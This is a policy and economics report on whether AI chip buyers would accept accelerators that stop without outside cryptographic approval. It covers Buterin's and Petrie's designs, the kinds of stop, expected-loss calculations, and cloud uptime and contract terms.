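# Would buyers accept AI chips that stop without outside approval?

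## What buyers would be asked to accept

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. The most familiar kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), and the most prominent maker is the American company Nvidia. Owners link thousands of accelerators together and either use the combined computing power ("compute") themselves or rent it out. The largest AI models need a great deal of compute, so some people who worry about dangerous AI want to control its development by controlling the chips.

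Some proposals involve a disableable chip, an accelerator that stops or slows sharply unless an outside body keeps renewing its approval. These outside bodies are called signers because they would renew approval with a cryptographic signature, a piece of data that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An accelerator that needs no such approval is an uncontrolled chip. As of December 2026, no chip known to be on sale is disableable in this sense, so nobody has had to decide whether to buy one. The evidence about what buyers would do comes from existing contracts, from how the same buyers have treated milder controls, and from worked estimates.

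### Who buys accelerators

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They buy accelerators to train their own models, run their own products and rent to customers alongside storage, databases and ordinary computing. A neocloud is a smaller cloud company whose main business is renting out accelerators, so it has little else to sell when its chips stop. *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026) gives IREN of Australia and the Dutch-based Nebius as examples of neoclouds.

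A sovereign buyer is a government, or a company acting for one, that buys accelerators for national use. According to a press-release summary by Quiver Quantitative, South Korea's science ministry is deploying more than 250,000 Nvidia GPUs across national computing centres and local cloud companies, partly to develop Korean-language models. Governments also buy for security work. NVIDIA (2025) announced seven new systems for the Argonne and Los Alamos national laboratories, which serve the US Department of Energy's security, science and energy programmes.

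The last kind of buyer is the ordinary company that wants accelerators for its own business. Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group are all installing them in Korea, partly to improve their manufacturing. Many ordinary companies rent accelerators instead, and would encounter the terms of a disableable chip through their cloud contracts.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a simple version of the idea in January 2025. His first choice in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) was to make the people who build, deploy and use AI legally liable for the harm it does, but he would support the hardware scheme if something stronger proved necessary. The scheme is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, so that people have time to prepare.

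Under Buterin's proposal, industrial-scale AI hardware would carry an extra trusted chip. The hardware would keep running only if that chip received all three required signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. The same signatures would serve every machine in the world, so the signers could not practically keep one running without keeping all of them running. The hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter, which would make it difficult for signers to privately approve a favoured operator.

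The all-or-nothing rule is meant to limit military exemptions. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt their own forces from any safety law. A signature that works everywhere or nowhere leaves much less room for exemptions than a legal order to shut down. The scheme excludes consumer devices, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending it to them.

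For buyers, the most important part of his argument is the claim that, until the critical moment, "merely having the capability to soft-pause would cause little harm to developers". He offers no estimate to support it. The claim is plausible if the signatures arrive every week and nobody who deals with the chips' owner demands better terms because they might not. The second condition is more doubtful. A customer who wants guaranteed uptime might pay less, and an insurer or lender might charge more, because the chips could stop. The owner would then bear a cost even if they never did.

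The scheme also depends on buyers more than its author makes explicit. If disableable chips hold 60% of the world's compute, stopping all of them cuts compute by only 60%. A 90% cut requires at least 90% of compute to be in disableable chips, which means replacing or vastly outnumbering the accelerators already in service. Every buyer who keeps old chips, or finds a supplier of uncontrolled ones, reduces the largest cut a pause can achieve.

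### Petrie's licences

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie, a researcher on hardware controls for AI, proposes a circuit-level design that places thousands of small "security blocks" in each accelerator. Each block performs a minor operation that the chip needs, such as sending a packet of data left or right, but only if it has recently received authorisation. Petrie chose this approach, known as a dead man's switch, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place whose owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet. Since the chip needs an "on" signal to keep working, the owner cannot keep it running by blocking signals.

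One round of approval goes as follows.

1. The security block generates a long random number, called a nonce.
2. The number goes to the authorising body, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. The authorising body uses its secret key to make a licence that is valid for that number only, and returns it.
4. The block checks the licence against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the circuit. If the licence is genuine, the block adds a set amount to a stored usage allowance.
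5. The block takes one off the allowance for each operation it performs. At zero it ceases to perform that operation, and the chip can no longer compute properly.
6. Every time the chip powers on, the allowance starts again at zero.

The random number prevents owners from reusing licences. A licence saved from last month would not work, because the block has since produced a different number. The allowance is measured in operations instead of days, so a busy chip uses up a licence faster than an idle one.

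A power cut or routine restart wipes out whatever allowance the chips have left, however recently they got it. The operator therefore needs the authorising body's approval after every restart as well as at every renewal. If a site lost its power and its outside connection together, its chips would stay idle after the power came back until the connection returned.

The design would take up little of the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion. The burden would fall on whoever issues the licences. In a side calculation, Petrie assumes a thousand blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day, or two billion licences a day. Buterin's scheme would need three signatures a week for the whole world.

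The chief strength of the design is that an attacker who wants to run a stolen chip has to defeat most of its thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. For the owner, though, each block is also a place where a fault in the checking circuit could spoil a calculation. Testing on real silicon is needed to find out how often that would happen.

### Four ways the chips could stop

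An *ordered pause*, which Buterin's scheme is designed to allow, is a stop that the signers intend and that applies to all chips at once. A *lapse* is an unintended stop, caused by an approval that came late or never arrived, perhaps because a signer's equipment failed or a cable broke. With a dead man's switch, the two look identical from inside the data centre because the operator sees only that no approval came, and has to learn the reason through some other channel. Because all three international bodies must sign, chips stop worldwide if any one of them fails to approve, deliberately or not. This makes a pause easy to start and hard for a reluctant signer to prevent, but it also makes lapses more likely.

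In a *targeted refusal*, an authorising body withholds approval from one buyer or country while others' chips keep running. Petrie's licences allow this with no extra mechanism. Each licence answers one random number from one block, so an authorising body that stops answering a company's numbers stops only that company's chips. The company might try to send its numbers through a friendly firm that still receives approval, since a random number does not identify its origin, but Petrie also describes a variant that includes the block's identity in the number, which would reveal where it came from. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, an earlier and broader study by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), presents the ability to single out one user as a benefit, because an authority could decline to renew the licence of a developer that had broken a regulation.

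Buterin's shared signatures do not permit targeted refusal, provided that every chip in the world carries the same public keys. Petrie recommends giving different batches of chips different keys, so that a thief who steals one key unlocks only one batch. That is sensible for his own design, but with shared signatures it would make it possible to refuse approval to individual batches. Shared signatures also have a technical drawback. Because the same signature serves every chip, it cannot be tied to a number generated by one chip, so the hardware needs another way to tell this week's signature from an old one, such as a protected clock or a counter. Buterin leaves this open.

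A *hostile stop* is caused by someone who has attacked or taken over the approval system. If all three signatures are required, an attacker needs to stop only one signer from signing. Petrie considers a worse case, in which the attacker destroys every copy of the signing keys and the chips never run again, because the matching public keys are built into the circuit. He proposes keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions and using specialised hardware to hold the keys. Theft has the opposite effect, because a thief can issue unlimited licences and keep chips running that should stop. The usual protection against theft is to require several independent parties to act together to use the keys. But each additional required party is another that might fail to act, so this protection raises the risk of a lapse.

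### The terms a buyer would ask about

A buyer's lawyers and engineers would want to know who signs the approvals, how long each one lasts (the approval period), how long the chips keep running after it expires (the grace period), whether they then stop or only slow down, and which chips are covered. The published designs specify these terms unevenly.

| Term | Buterin | Petrie | Petrie and colleagues |
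|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | Three major international bodies, all of which must sign | Left open; perhaps a domestic regulator or the parties to an international agreement | Anything from one government to a majority, or all, of a group |
| Approval period | One week | A set number of operations; days, in the discussion of network failures | Adjustable |
| Grace period | None specified | None beyond the unused allowance | A permanent reduced mode could take its place |
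| Stop or slowdown | Stop | Stop | Either |
| Chips covered | Industrial-scale hardware; consumer devices exempt | Future AI accelerators | Frontier AI chips, with possible exemptions for small clusters |

After the signers decide on a pause, chips could keep running for at most the approval period plus the grace period. With weekly approvals and three days' grace, that is ten days. Buyers would want both periods to be long. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, partly with buyers in mind, so that an operator who loses the network has time to get new licences by satellite or on a storage device carried to the site. People who want a pause to take effect quickly would want shorter periods.

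The choice between a stop and a slowdown could matter even more, at least to a company that mainly runs finished models for customers. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline" mode for chips whose licence has expired. It might permit any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous, or certain named tasks, such as running one approved model with its safeguards in place. A cloud company could then keep serving some customers during a pause in training new models. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline rules, so a loophole might stay open for the life of the chip, and a model approved as safe might later turn out to be dangerous.

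A cloud company would ask whether the rules cover its competitors' chips, and a defence ministry would ask whether they cover its own. A buyer that already owns many chips would want to know whether the rules apply to them.

### From monitoring to global signatures

Chips that can be disabled are the strictest in a range of controls. The mildest is voluntary monitoring, in which the owner installs software that reports on the chips and is free to remove it. Next is compulsory location verification, in which the maker or a government requires evidence of where a chip is but cannot shut it down. One method measures how long the chip takes to reply to a signal from a computer in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near that computer. Petrie and colleagues expect this method usually to identify the country a chip is in, but little more.

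Other controls go further and can take the use of a chip away from its owner. The mildest is a binding commitment, in which owners lock their own chips into a set of rules for a fixed time. Under a location restriction, a chip switches to a limited mode when it cannot confirm that it is somewhere permitted. Buyers could also face compulsory updates to firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. The same study suggests that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Whoever issues the updates could stop a chip by withholding them, so a buyer who refused licences but accepted compulsory updates would still give an outside party most of the control that licences would.

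Operating licences come after that, and global signatures come last because they can halt the most chips at once. Some buyers would reverse the last two steps. A government that fears a rival more than it fears a worldwide pause has good reason to find Buterin's global signatures milder, since nobody could use them against that country alone. An American hyperscaler that trusts its own regulator might well prefer the licence.

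Only the first two steps are in commercial use. Nvidia's monitoring software has no kill switch, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. The software was largely optional until 30 November 2026, when the company said it would make it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The Chip Security Act, which would add to American controls on chip exports, was still a bill in early December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In *Kill switch*, a newspaper column of November 2026, Sharma found no widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting that it had remotely disabled chips in service over an export violation. He added that chips on general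 sale usually have no kill switch, although manufacturers disclose little on the subject.

The later steps are still proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes licences of this kind in its plan for a worldwide "pause button" but says that mechanisms requiring hardware changes are among those not ready for use. Petrie's security blocks would require a new generation of chips. He thinks the fastest route is a firmware version that relies on chips' existing security features, though a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it. This version might also work on chips that buyers already own, in which case some buyers would be deciding whether to accept an update rather than whether to buy a chip.

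## Working out what a stop would cost

A buyer can calculate the expected yearly cost of a disableable chip's terms by multiplying four numbers for each kind of stop, then adding the results. These are the chance of the stop in a given year, how long it lasts, the share of the buyer's compute it removes, and what the whole fleet earns in an hour.

> Expected yearly loss = sum, over the kinds of stop, of (yearly probability × length in hours × share of compute lost × hourly income)

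"Expected" here means an average over many possible years. In most years the buyer would lose nothing, and in a bad year it would lose far more than the average. When Vitalik Buterin claims that an unused pause button does little harm, he is in effect claiming that the expected loss is small.

### What the chips earn

A cloud company that owns 100,000 accelerators and rents them all out would earn $274,000 an hour, or about $2.40 billion a year, at a rental price of $2.74 per hour. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), that was the level of an index of completed rentals of Nvidia's H100 at neoclouds on 16 October. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, but the index is the better figure because it reflects what customers paid.

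Newer chips earn much more, and their prices can move quickly. *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (Asianet Newsable), citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that rents for the H200, the H100's successor, rose 160% between January and the autumn, while H100 rents rose only 35%. SpaceX, which rents out a large fleet, then cut its price for smaller clusters of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. In December 2026 S&P Global Energy announced daily price assessments for four Nvidia models, so a buyer can now put a current figure into the formula.

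The hourly price changes the dollar amounts but not the percentages, because it multiplies both the loss and the income. A pause that costs 1.4% of income at $2.74 an hour also costs 1.4% at $12.

The example also assumes that customers rent every chip for every hour. Nvidia told investors in November that cloud companies were using all the compute it had supplied, according to *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* from IT之家, a Chinese technology site. It also said that some customers were paying up to twice the original price to renew multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and brokers told The Information, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that AI start-ups that had rented too much were quietly trying to pass on the excess. If customers rented only 80% of the hours, the fleet would earn $1.92 billion,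 and every dollar figure below would fall by a fifth.

### The cost of late signatures

Suppose three signers must each approve every week, each is on time in 99.9% of weeks, and the chips have no grace period. The 99.9% is an assumption, since no international body has ever done this job.

The chance that all three signers are on time in a given week is 0.999^3, or about 99.7%. The chance that they are on time 52 weeks in a row is 0.999^156, or about 86%. The buyer therefore has about a 14% chance of at least one lapse a year, even though each signer would be late only about once in 19 years.

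A 12-hour lapse costs the fleet 12 × $274,000, or about $3.3 million. There are 0.156 lapses a year on average, slightly more than the 14% chance of at least one because some years have more than one. The expected loss is therefore about $510,000 a year, or 0.02% of income.

| Each signer on time | Chance of at least one lapse a year | Expected yearly loss from 12-hour lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% of weeks | 1.5% | $51,000 |
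| 99.9% of weeks | 14% | $510,000 |
| 99% of weeks | 79% | $5.1 million |

The calculation assumes that the signers fail independently. If all three always failed together, perhaps because they relied on the same telecoms provider, the chance of a lapse would drop from 14% to about 5% a year, since three late signatures in one week cause only one stop. But a fault that disabled all three might take longer to repair.

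Requiring approvals more often raises the risk of a lapse. If the three signers had to approve daily, with the same 99.9% reliability each time, the chance of at least one lapse a year would rise to about 67%. Even a short grace period would greatly reduce that risk, because a signature that came 12 hours late would then not stop the chips.

### Why the rare pause matters more

A pause near the middle of Buterin's ranges would stop 95% of compute for 18 months. For the example fleet, it would cost 1.5 years × 95% × $2.40 billion in annual income, or about $3.4 billion. If the chance of such a pause is 1% a year, the expected loss is $34 million a year, or 1.4% of income. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $171 million a year, or 7.1%.

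The pause would last more than a thousand times as long as a 12-hour lapse, so even a very unlikely pause has a higher expected cost than the lapses. The two would cost the same only if the yearly chance of a pause were about one in 6,700. Lapses would cost as much as a 1% yearly chance of a pause only if the fleet had about ten of them a year, which would mean each signer being late in about 7% of weeks.

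The other two kinds of stop fit the same formula. The table adds one example of each, a six-month refusal to approve this one company and an attack that destroys the signing keys. Petrie's chips would never run again after the attack, so the table counts four more years of income as lost. The probabilities of the refusal and the attack only illustrate the sizes involved.

| Kind of stop | Assumed yearly chance | Length and share of compute lost | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Share of income |
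|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | 0.156 (average number) | 12 hours, all | $3.3 million | $0.5 million | 0.02% |
| Ordered pause | 1% | 18 months, 95% | $3.4 billion | $34 million | 1.4% |
| Ordered pause | 5% | 18 months, 95% | $3.4 billion | $171 million | 7.1% |
| Targeted refusal | 1% | 6 months, all | $1.2 billion | $12 million | 0.5% |
| Hostile stop, keys destroyed | 0.1% | 4 years, all | $9.6 billion | $9.6 million | 0.4% |

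The figures are much larger for the biggest deals. Sen reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. On that contract alone, a 12-hour lapse would interrupt about $51 million of service, and the 18-month pause about $53 billion.

Nobody can say with confidence whether the yearly chance of a pause is 1%, 5% or something else. The signing bodies do not exist, so nobody knows who would sit on them or what would persuade them to stop signing. The chance would also change as AI became more capable, and might rise quickly in the months when it mattered most.

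It would take many years of experience to learn how likely a pause is. If the true chance were 26% a year, ten years in a row without a pause would still happen about one time in twenty. By the same standard, it would take about 300 years without a pause to rule out a yearly chance above 1%. It is much easier to measure how often signers miss a deadline. About 3,000 on-time signatures in a row would be good evidence that the signers are at least 99.9% reliable, and three signers who rehearsed every hour could produce that many in six weeks.

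Signers could publish the conditions under which they would order a pause, so that outsiders could debate how likely those conditions are. Until then, a buyer should use a range of probabilities and check whether its decision changes within that range. A company that would accept disableable chips at a 1% yearly chance of a pause but refuse them at 5% cannot decide by refining its estimate of lapses in approval.

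The loss would also be uneven, although it averages 1.4% a year. The buyer would lose nothing until the pause came, and then almost all its income for a year and a half. A hyperscaler with other businesses might survive that, but a neocloud with large debts probably would not, so the neocloud has reason to value the risk at more than its average cost.

### Would the chips have stopped anyway?

Supporters of disableable chips can object that the chips would not cause most of this cost. If AI became dangerous enough for three international bodies to stop signing, governments might well order data centres to shut. Companies with uncontrolled chips would then lose their income too.

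The accounting principle is right. A buyer choosing between two chips should count only the difference between them:

> Extra loss from a disableable chip = expected loss with the disableable chip − expected loss with an uncontrolled chip

If the yearly chance of an ordered pause is 1%, and in four cases out of five the law would have shut the same data centres on the same day anyway, then the chips add a loss in only one case out of five. The expected loss therefore falls by 80%, from $34 million a year to about $7 million.

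But a legal order would probably take longer than the chips to stop the fleet, because governments have to pass or invoke the law, owners can challenge it in court, and officials have to check that sites have complied. If it took three months longer, an owner of disableable chips would lose an extra three months' income, about $570 million, even in cases where a legal order would also have stopped the fleet. Including this raises the expected extra loss to about $11 million a year, a third of the original figure.

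The objection is also hard to reconcile with Buterin's expectation that a law would exempt armed forces. If he is right, some buyers' chips would keep running under the law but stop under the hardware scheme, so the scheme would add the full cost of a stop for those buyers. A defence ministry is the clearest example, and a cloud company with military customers might be another.

Having the button could also change the probability of a stop. Withholding a signature takes much less effort than closing thousands of buildings, so signers might order a pause in a situation where legislators would only have argued about one. But the button could also make a stop less likely, because a government that knew it could stop the chips within a week might feel able to wait when it would otherwise have shut data centres early as a precaution. Nobody has evidence about which effect would be larger.

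Legislators' proposals so far give the objection only limited support. *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, a report in the US Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網, describes a growing number of Democratic legislators who want to restrict where companies build data centres or to pause construction. These proposals would affect owners of either kind of chip, but they apply to new buildings and would not shut down sites already operating. An owner of uncontrolled chips therefore faces some legal risk, though probably less than a pause scheme would impose.

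The objection does not apply to lapses or hostile stops. No law would have shut the data centre because a signer's equipment broke, so the buyer should count all the losses from these stops.

### Starting again

The formula so far assumes that chips earn their full income as soon as approval returns. But a company training a model has to reload its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model, and repeat any work done since then. Engineers also have to find the machines that fail to restart. If this takes three hours, a 12-hour lapse costs 15 hours of income, or $4.1 million instead of $3.3 million. The increase is proportionally larger for short lapses, since a one-hour lapse would cost four hours of income.

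Restarting every site at once creates problems that restarting a single site does not. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that starting or stopping a large training job can change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly, which strains the electricity grid. If a late global signature arrived and every site started up immediately, power demand would jump on many grids within the same few minutes. Operators would probably have to take turns restarting, and those that restarted last would lose the most.

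Petrie's design could also create a queue for licences after a stop. In his example of a million chips, all one billion security blocks would need a new licence at the same time. An authorising body with just enough capacity for its normal work, two licences per block per day, would take 12 hours to issue them all. With ten times that capacity it would take a little over an hour, so a buyer might ask how much spare capacity the authorising body keeps. Buterin's shared signatures avoid the queue.

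After a long pause, owners would also have to win back customers. Sen describes SpaceX looking for new tenants for about 50,000 H200 chips whose lease Anthropic was reportedly not renewing. It offered them at around $5 an hour, when the reported market price was $6.53. If the example fleet had to offer a similar 23% discount for a year after a pause, the pause would cost about $560 million more. Demand that built up during the pause might instead push prices up.

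### What the remaining compute would be worth

If a pause removed 95% of the world's compute, the remaining 5% would become much more valuable. An owner who kept 5% of its fleet running would lose no income if the rental price rose twentyfold, from $2.74 to about $55 an hour.

How much the price rises depends on how strongly customers react to it. If they spend the same total amount whatever the price, cutting the supply to a twentieth raises the price twentyfold. If each 1% rise in price instead cuts the compute they want by 2%, the price rises only to about 4.5 times its normal level, and the owner would keep about 22% of its normal income.

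Some evidence suggests that total spending stays fairly steady when prices change. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text, and token prices fell sharply in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that usage rose but spending slowed. However, we can infer little from falls in the price of using AI models about what customers would do if the price of compute rose several-fold in a week. A government that had just agreed to an emergency pause might also ration the remaining compute or cap its price.

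Most buyers of disableable chips could not count on this extra income. Under Buterin's all-or-nothing rule, the 5% still running would mostly be uncontrolled chips or exempt hardware. A company whose whole fleet was disableable would have nothing left to rent out, so it would lose 100% of its income instead of 95%. It might also have to rent scarce compute from someone else, at the higher price, to keep a hospital's or a bank's systems running.

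A stop might only delay some of the income. Asianet Newsable reports that even Nvidia's six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in late 2026 than in January. If old chips stay this valuable, a fleet that stood idle for 18 months could earn money for longer at the end of its life, unless better chips have replaced it by then.

### Ordinary failures and simultaneous ones

Data-centre operators already deal with hardware that stops without warning. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Because the chips in a training run work in step, one fault can halt them all. The run still spent more than 90% of its time training, because most recoveries were automatic and only three interruptions needed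 significant manual work.

By 2025 the best operators were losing less. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan et al., 2025) describes a three-month training run on 9,600 GPUs that made progress 97% of the time. If the example fleet lost 3% of its income to ordinary failures, they would cost it $72 million a year. That is about twice the expected loss from a 1% yearly chance of a pause, and less than half the expected loss from a 5% chance.

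Ordinary server failures don't show that buyers already accept risks of this kind, because an operator can cover independent failures with spare servers. Suppose the 100,000 accelerators sit in 12,500 servers, and each server is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others. The share out of action at any moment would almost always be between 0.7% and 1.3%. If the operator keeps 1.5% of its servers in reserve, customers will rarely notice a failure, and the operator can treat the cost as a running expense, like electricity.

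Spare servers would not help when approval fails, because they would stop too. The company also could not move its customers to another region or buy capacity from a competitor that uses the same kind of chip. The losses would all happen at once, and insurers treat that very differently from the same losses spread over time.

How much a lapse matters depends on what the chips are doing. A training run that normally loses 3% of its time to faults loses about five hours a week, so a 12-hour lapse would lose it about as much time as two and a half ordinary weeks of faults. That would delay the model, but the engineers could still finish it. A bank that uses AI to check payments as they happen would be worse off, because it may never recover the business it lost that day.

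### Spotting a bad estimate

One way to catch errors in an estimate of what a stop would cost is to double the rental price and see whether the loss changes as a percentage of income. If it does, the estimate must include something that does not scale with rent, such as a penalty or a repair bill, which should be listed separately.

Another check is to see whether the spreadsheet caps each year's loss at that year's income. An 18-month pause costs more than a year's income, so such a cap will understate the loss. Counting all the lost income as lost profit overstates it, because a stopped chip uses almost no electricity. If each accelerator, with its cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner saves about 11 cents an hour, or 4% of the rent. The owner may not save even that if it has promised to pay for the power whether or not it uses it.

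An estimate for a hyperscaler should not rely heavily on neocloud rents, and the published indexes draw mostly on neoclouds, according to 世界新聞網. Hyperscalers use many of their chips for their own products, where an hour of compute may bring in far more than its rental price.

The most serious omission from a cost estimate is usually the losses of the buyer's customers. Suppose a software company pays the buyer $1 in rent for every $5 it earns from a product that runs on the chips. If the chips stop, the company loses $5 of sales but saves $1 of rent, so it is $4 worse off, and the buyer loses $1. At that ratio, a 12-hour lapse that costs the buyer $3.3 million costs its customers another $13 million. Adding the customers' full $5 of lost sales to the buyer's $1 would count the rent twice.

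The $13 million belongs in the buyer's own estimate only if its customers can pass the loss back. They might do so by claiming compensation, insisting on a lower rent before they sign, or moving to a cloud company with uncontrolled chips. If they can't, the loss is still real but will not affect the purchase. A company that both owns the chips and runs the product, such as a carmaker with its own data centre, bears the whole $5.

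## Writing uptime promises and contracts around a possible stop

When a cloud company's chips stop today, its customers usually get a discount on a later bill and absorb their own lost sales. On those terms, the example fleet's customers would bear most of the $13 million that a 12-hour lapse would cost them. But nobody wrote these contracts with chips that can be disabled in mind, and some ordinary clauses would have odd results if chips stopped because a signature was late.

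### The promised percentage

A service-level agreement is the part of a cloud contract in which the provider promises that its service will be up for a certain percentage of the minutes in a month, and sets out what it owes if it falls short. Providers usually promise higher uptime to customers who spread their work over several sites, because a fire or power cut rarely stops every site.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out accelerators through its EC2 service. In its *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022), AWS commits to 99.99% uptime for customers with servers in at least two separate locations ("zones") in a region, and 99.5% for a single server. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* has the same figure for several zones and 99.9% for most single servers. Google also offers Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs without their having to manage servers.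 In the *Cloud Run Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, Google commits to 99.9% uptime for GPUs with backup in another zone and 99.5% without.

Microsoft's Azure cloud has separate terms for China, where 21Vianet runs it. In its *SLA for Virtual Machines*, 21Vianet promises 99.95% uptime for two or more servers in one group and 99.9% for a single server with the faster kinds of disk. Buyers outside China should check the worldwide terms, which Microsoft (2025) publishes separately.

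CoreWeave, an American neocloud, promises less in its standard terms. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) promise 99.9% uptime to customers who use several regions and 99% to those who use one. But Akamai (2026), also a smaller provider, guarantees 99.99% for a range of services that includes GPU rental.

| Promise | Downtime allowed in a year | In a 30-day month | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4 minutes | AWS and Google Cloud (several zones); Akamai |
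| 99.95% | 4.4 hours | 22 minutes | 21Vianet (two or more servers) |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 43 minutes | Google Cloud and 21Vianet (one server); CoreWeave (several regions) |
| 99.5% | 44 hours | 3.6 hours | AWS (one server); Google Cloud (GPUs without backup) |
| 99% | 88 hours | 7.2 hours | CoreWeave (one region) |

These providers measure uptime separately for each month. A 12-hour lapse in a 30-day month leaves 98.3% uptime, which is below every promise in the table. If uptime were measured over a year, the same lapse would still exceed the downtime allowed at 99.9% or 99.99%, but not at 99.5% or 99%.

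### Counting downtime and paying for it

A stopped accelerator might not count as downtime. Under the AWS agreement, a server is unavailable when it has no external connection. Google's definition adds the loss of access to the server's disk. When a disableable chip stops, the ordinary processor and network link in the same server keep working, so on a literal reading the server is still up. A customer with a long commitment would then owe full rent for accelerators that could not compute. AWS may choose to give credits when something outside its definition affects availability, but the customer has no right to them. Anyone renting disableable chips should first check that the contract's definition of downtime includes accelerators that fail to compute.

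If the stop counts as downtime, the customer gets service credits, which are discounts on later bills. AWS gives 10% of the month's bill for a small miss, 30% if uptime was between 95% and 99%, and 100% if it was below 95%. Google's middle rate is 25% for customers in several zones, while most customers with a single server get 10% until uptime falls below 95%.

These credits can be far larger than the rent for the missing hours. The example fleet earns about $197 million in a 30-day month. On AWS's terms, a 12-hour lapse would cost its owner $3.3 million in rent and about $58 million in credits. If each signer is on time in 99.9% of weeks, the credits would raise the expected yearly cost of lapses from $0.5 million to $9.6 million, or 0.4% of income. That is more than a quarter of the expected cost of a 1% yearly chance of a pause.

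The credits also grow in jumps. Once a stop passed 36 hours in a 30-day month, the fleet's owner would lose the whole month's rent, and further downtime that month would cost it nothing extra. An operator on these terms therefore has much more reason to worry about a two-day lapse than its length suggests.

Customers may collect less than these sums. Google Cloud requires them to claim credits within 60 days, and AWS requires them to do so by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident. AWS also excludes upfront payments when it calculates credits, so a customer that paid in advance gets a credit only on the small amount that remains. AWS, Google and CoreWeave make credits the customer's only remedy for missed uptime, as does Voltage Park, another neocloud, in its *Service Level Agreements*. If an attacker destroyed the signing keys, a neocloud's customers might hold credits towards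 chips that would never run again.

Contract exclusions could remove the credits. AWS owes nothing for downtime caused by factors outside its reasonable control, and 21Vianet's *SLA for SQL Database* has a similar limit. Google also excludes errors that result from third-party hardware or software, which covers Nvidia chips but not the accelerators Google designs itself. A Google customer could therefore get credits for a late signature when using Google's chips but not when using Nvidia's.

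### Following one lapse along the chain

Suppose a signature arrives 12 hours late and every chip in the example fleet stops. The chip maker and the server maker have already received their money. A hardware warranty normally covers defects, and a chip that stops when its approval expires is working as designed. The cloud operator would have a warranty claim if the checking circuit itself were faulty. Otherwise, the two companies would owe the operator only what they had separately promised about approvals. A server maker would be reluctant to make such a promise, because it neither designs the chip nor deals with the signers.

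The cloud operator loses rent and still has to pay for its buildings, staff and loans. How much it can recover from its customers depends on the contract. CoreWeave has published two large ones, its *Master Services Agreements* with OpenAI (May 2025) and Meta (December 2023). The commercially sensitive figures are blacked out in both.

Both contracts have a force majeure clause, which releases a party from a duty because of events beyond its control. If the lapse qualified, CoreWeave would not be liable to either customer for the interruption. OpenAI would immediately stop owing fees for the missing service. Meta would stop owing them only after the event had lasted for a period whose length CoreWeave has blacked out, so it would probably still have to pay during a short lapse.

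The AI company's bigger loss is lost sales, which it can rarely recover from its supplier. Both contracts rule out claims for lost revenue. The CoreWeave contract with Meta also rules out claims for lost profits, business interruption and "cover", the extra cost of buying a replacement elsewhere. The OpenAI contract makes exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which a late signature would not normally involve. Both contracts also have a general cap on liability.

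A stop would also affect the AI company's own customers, such as a bank that uses a model to check payments. Customers who pay for each use would owe nothing while the model is down, but the bank is unlikely to be compensated for lost business. If the AI company had promised its customers 99.9% uptime but its cloud operator had excluded approval failures from its own promise, the company could owe its customers credits and receive none from the operator.

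### Compute that never arrives

Large customers often reserve compute years ahead. CoreWeave earned 98% of its revenue from committed contracts in the first quarter of 2026 and had $98.8 billion of contracted services still to deliver at the end of March (CoreWeave, 2026). The $98.8 billion already allows for expected credits and delivery delays. CoreWeave bases that allowance on past experience and the facts of each contract, but nobody has experience of large fleets stopping for lack of approval.

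CoreWeave's backlog, a slightly broader measure, was $132.5 billion by the end of September. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) describes this as conditional on delivering the service and keeping it available. An investor therefore can't count on an operator receiving its full backlog if its chips stop running.

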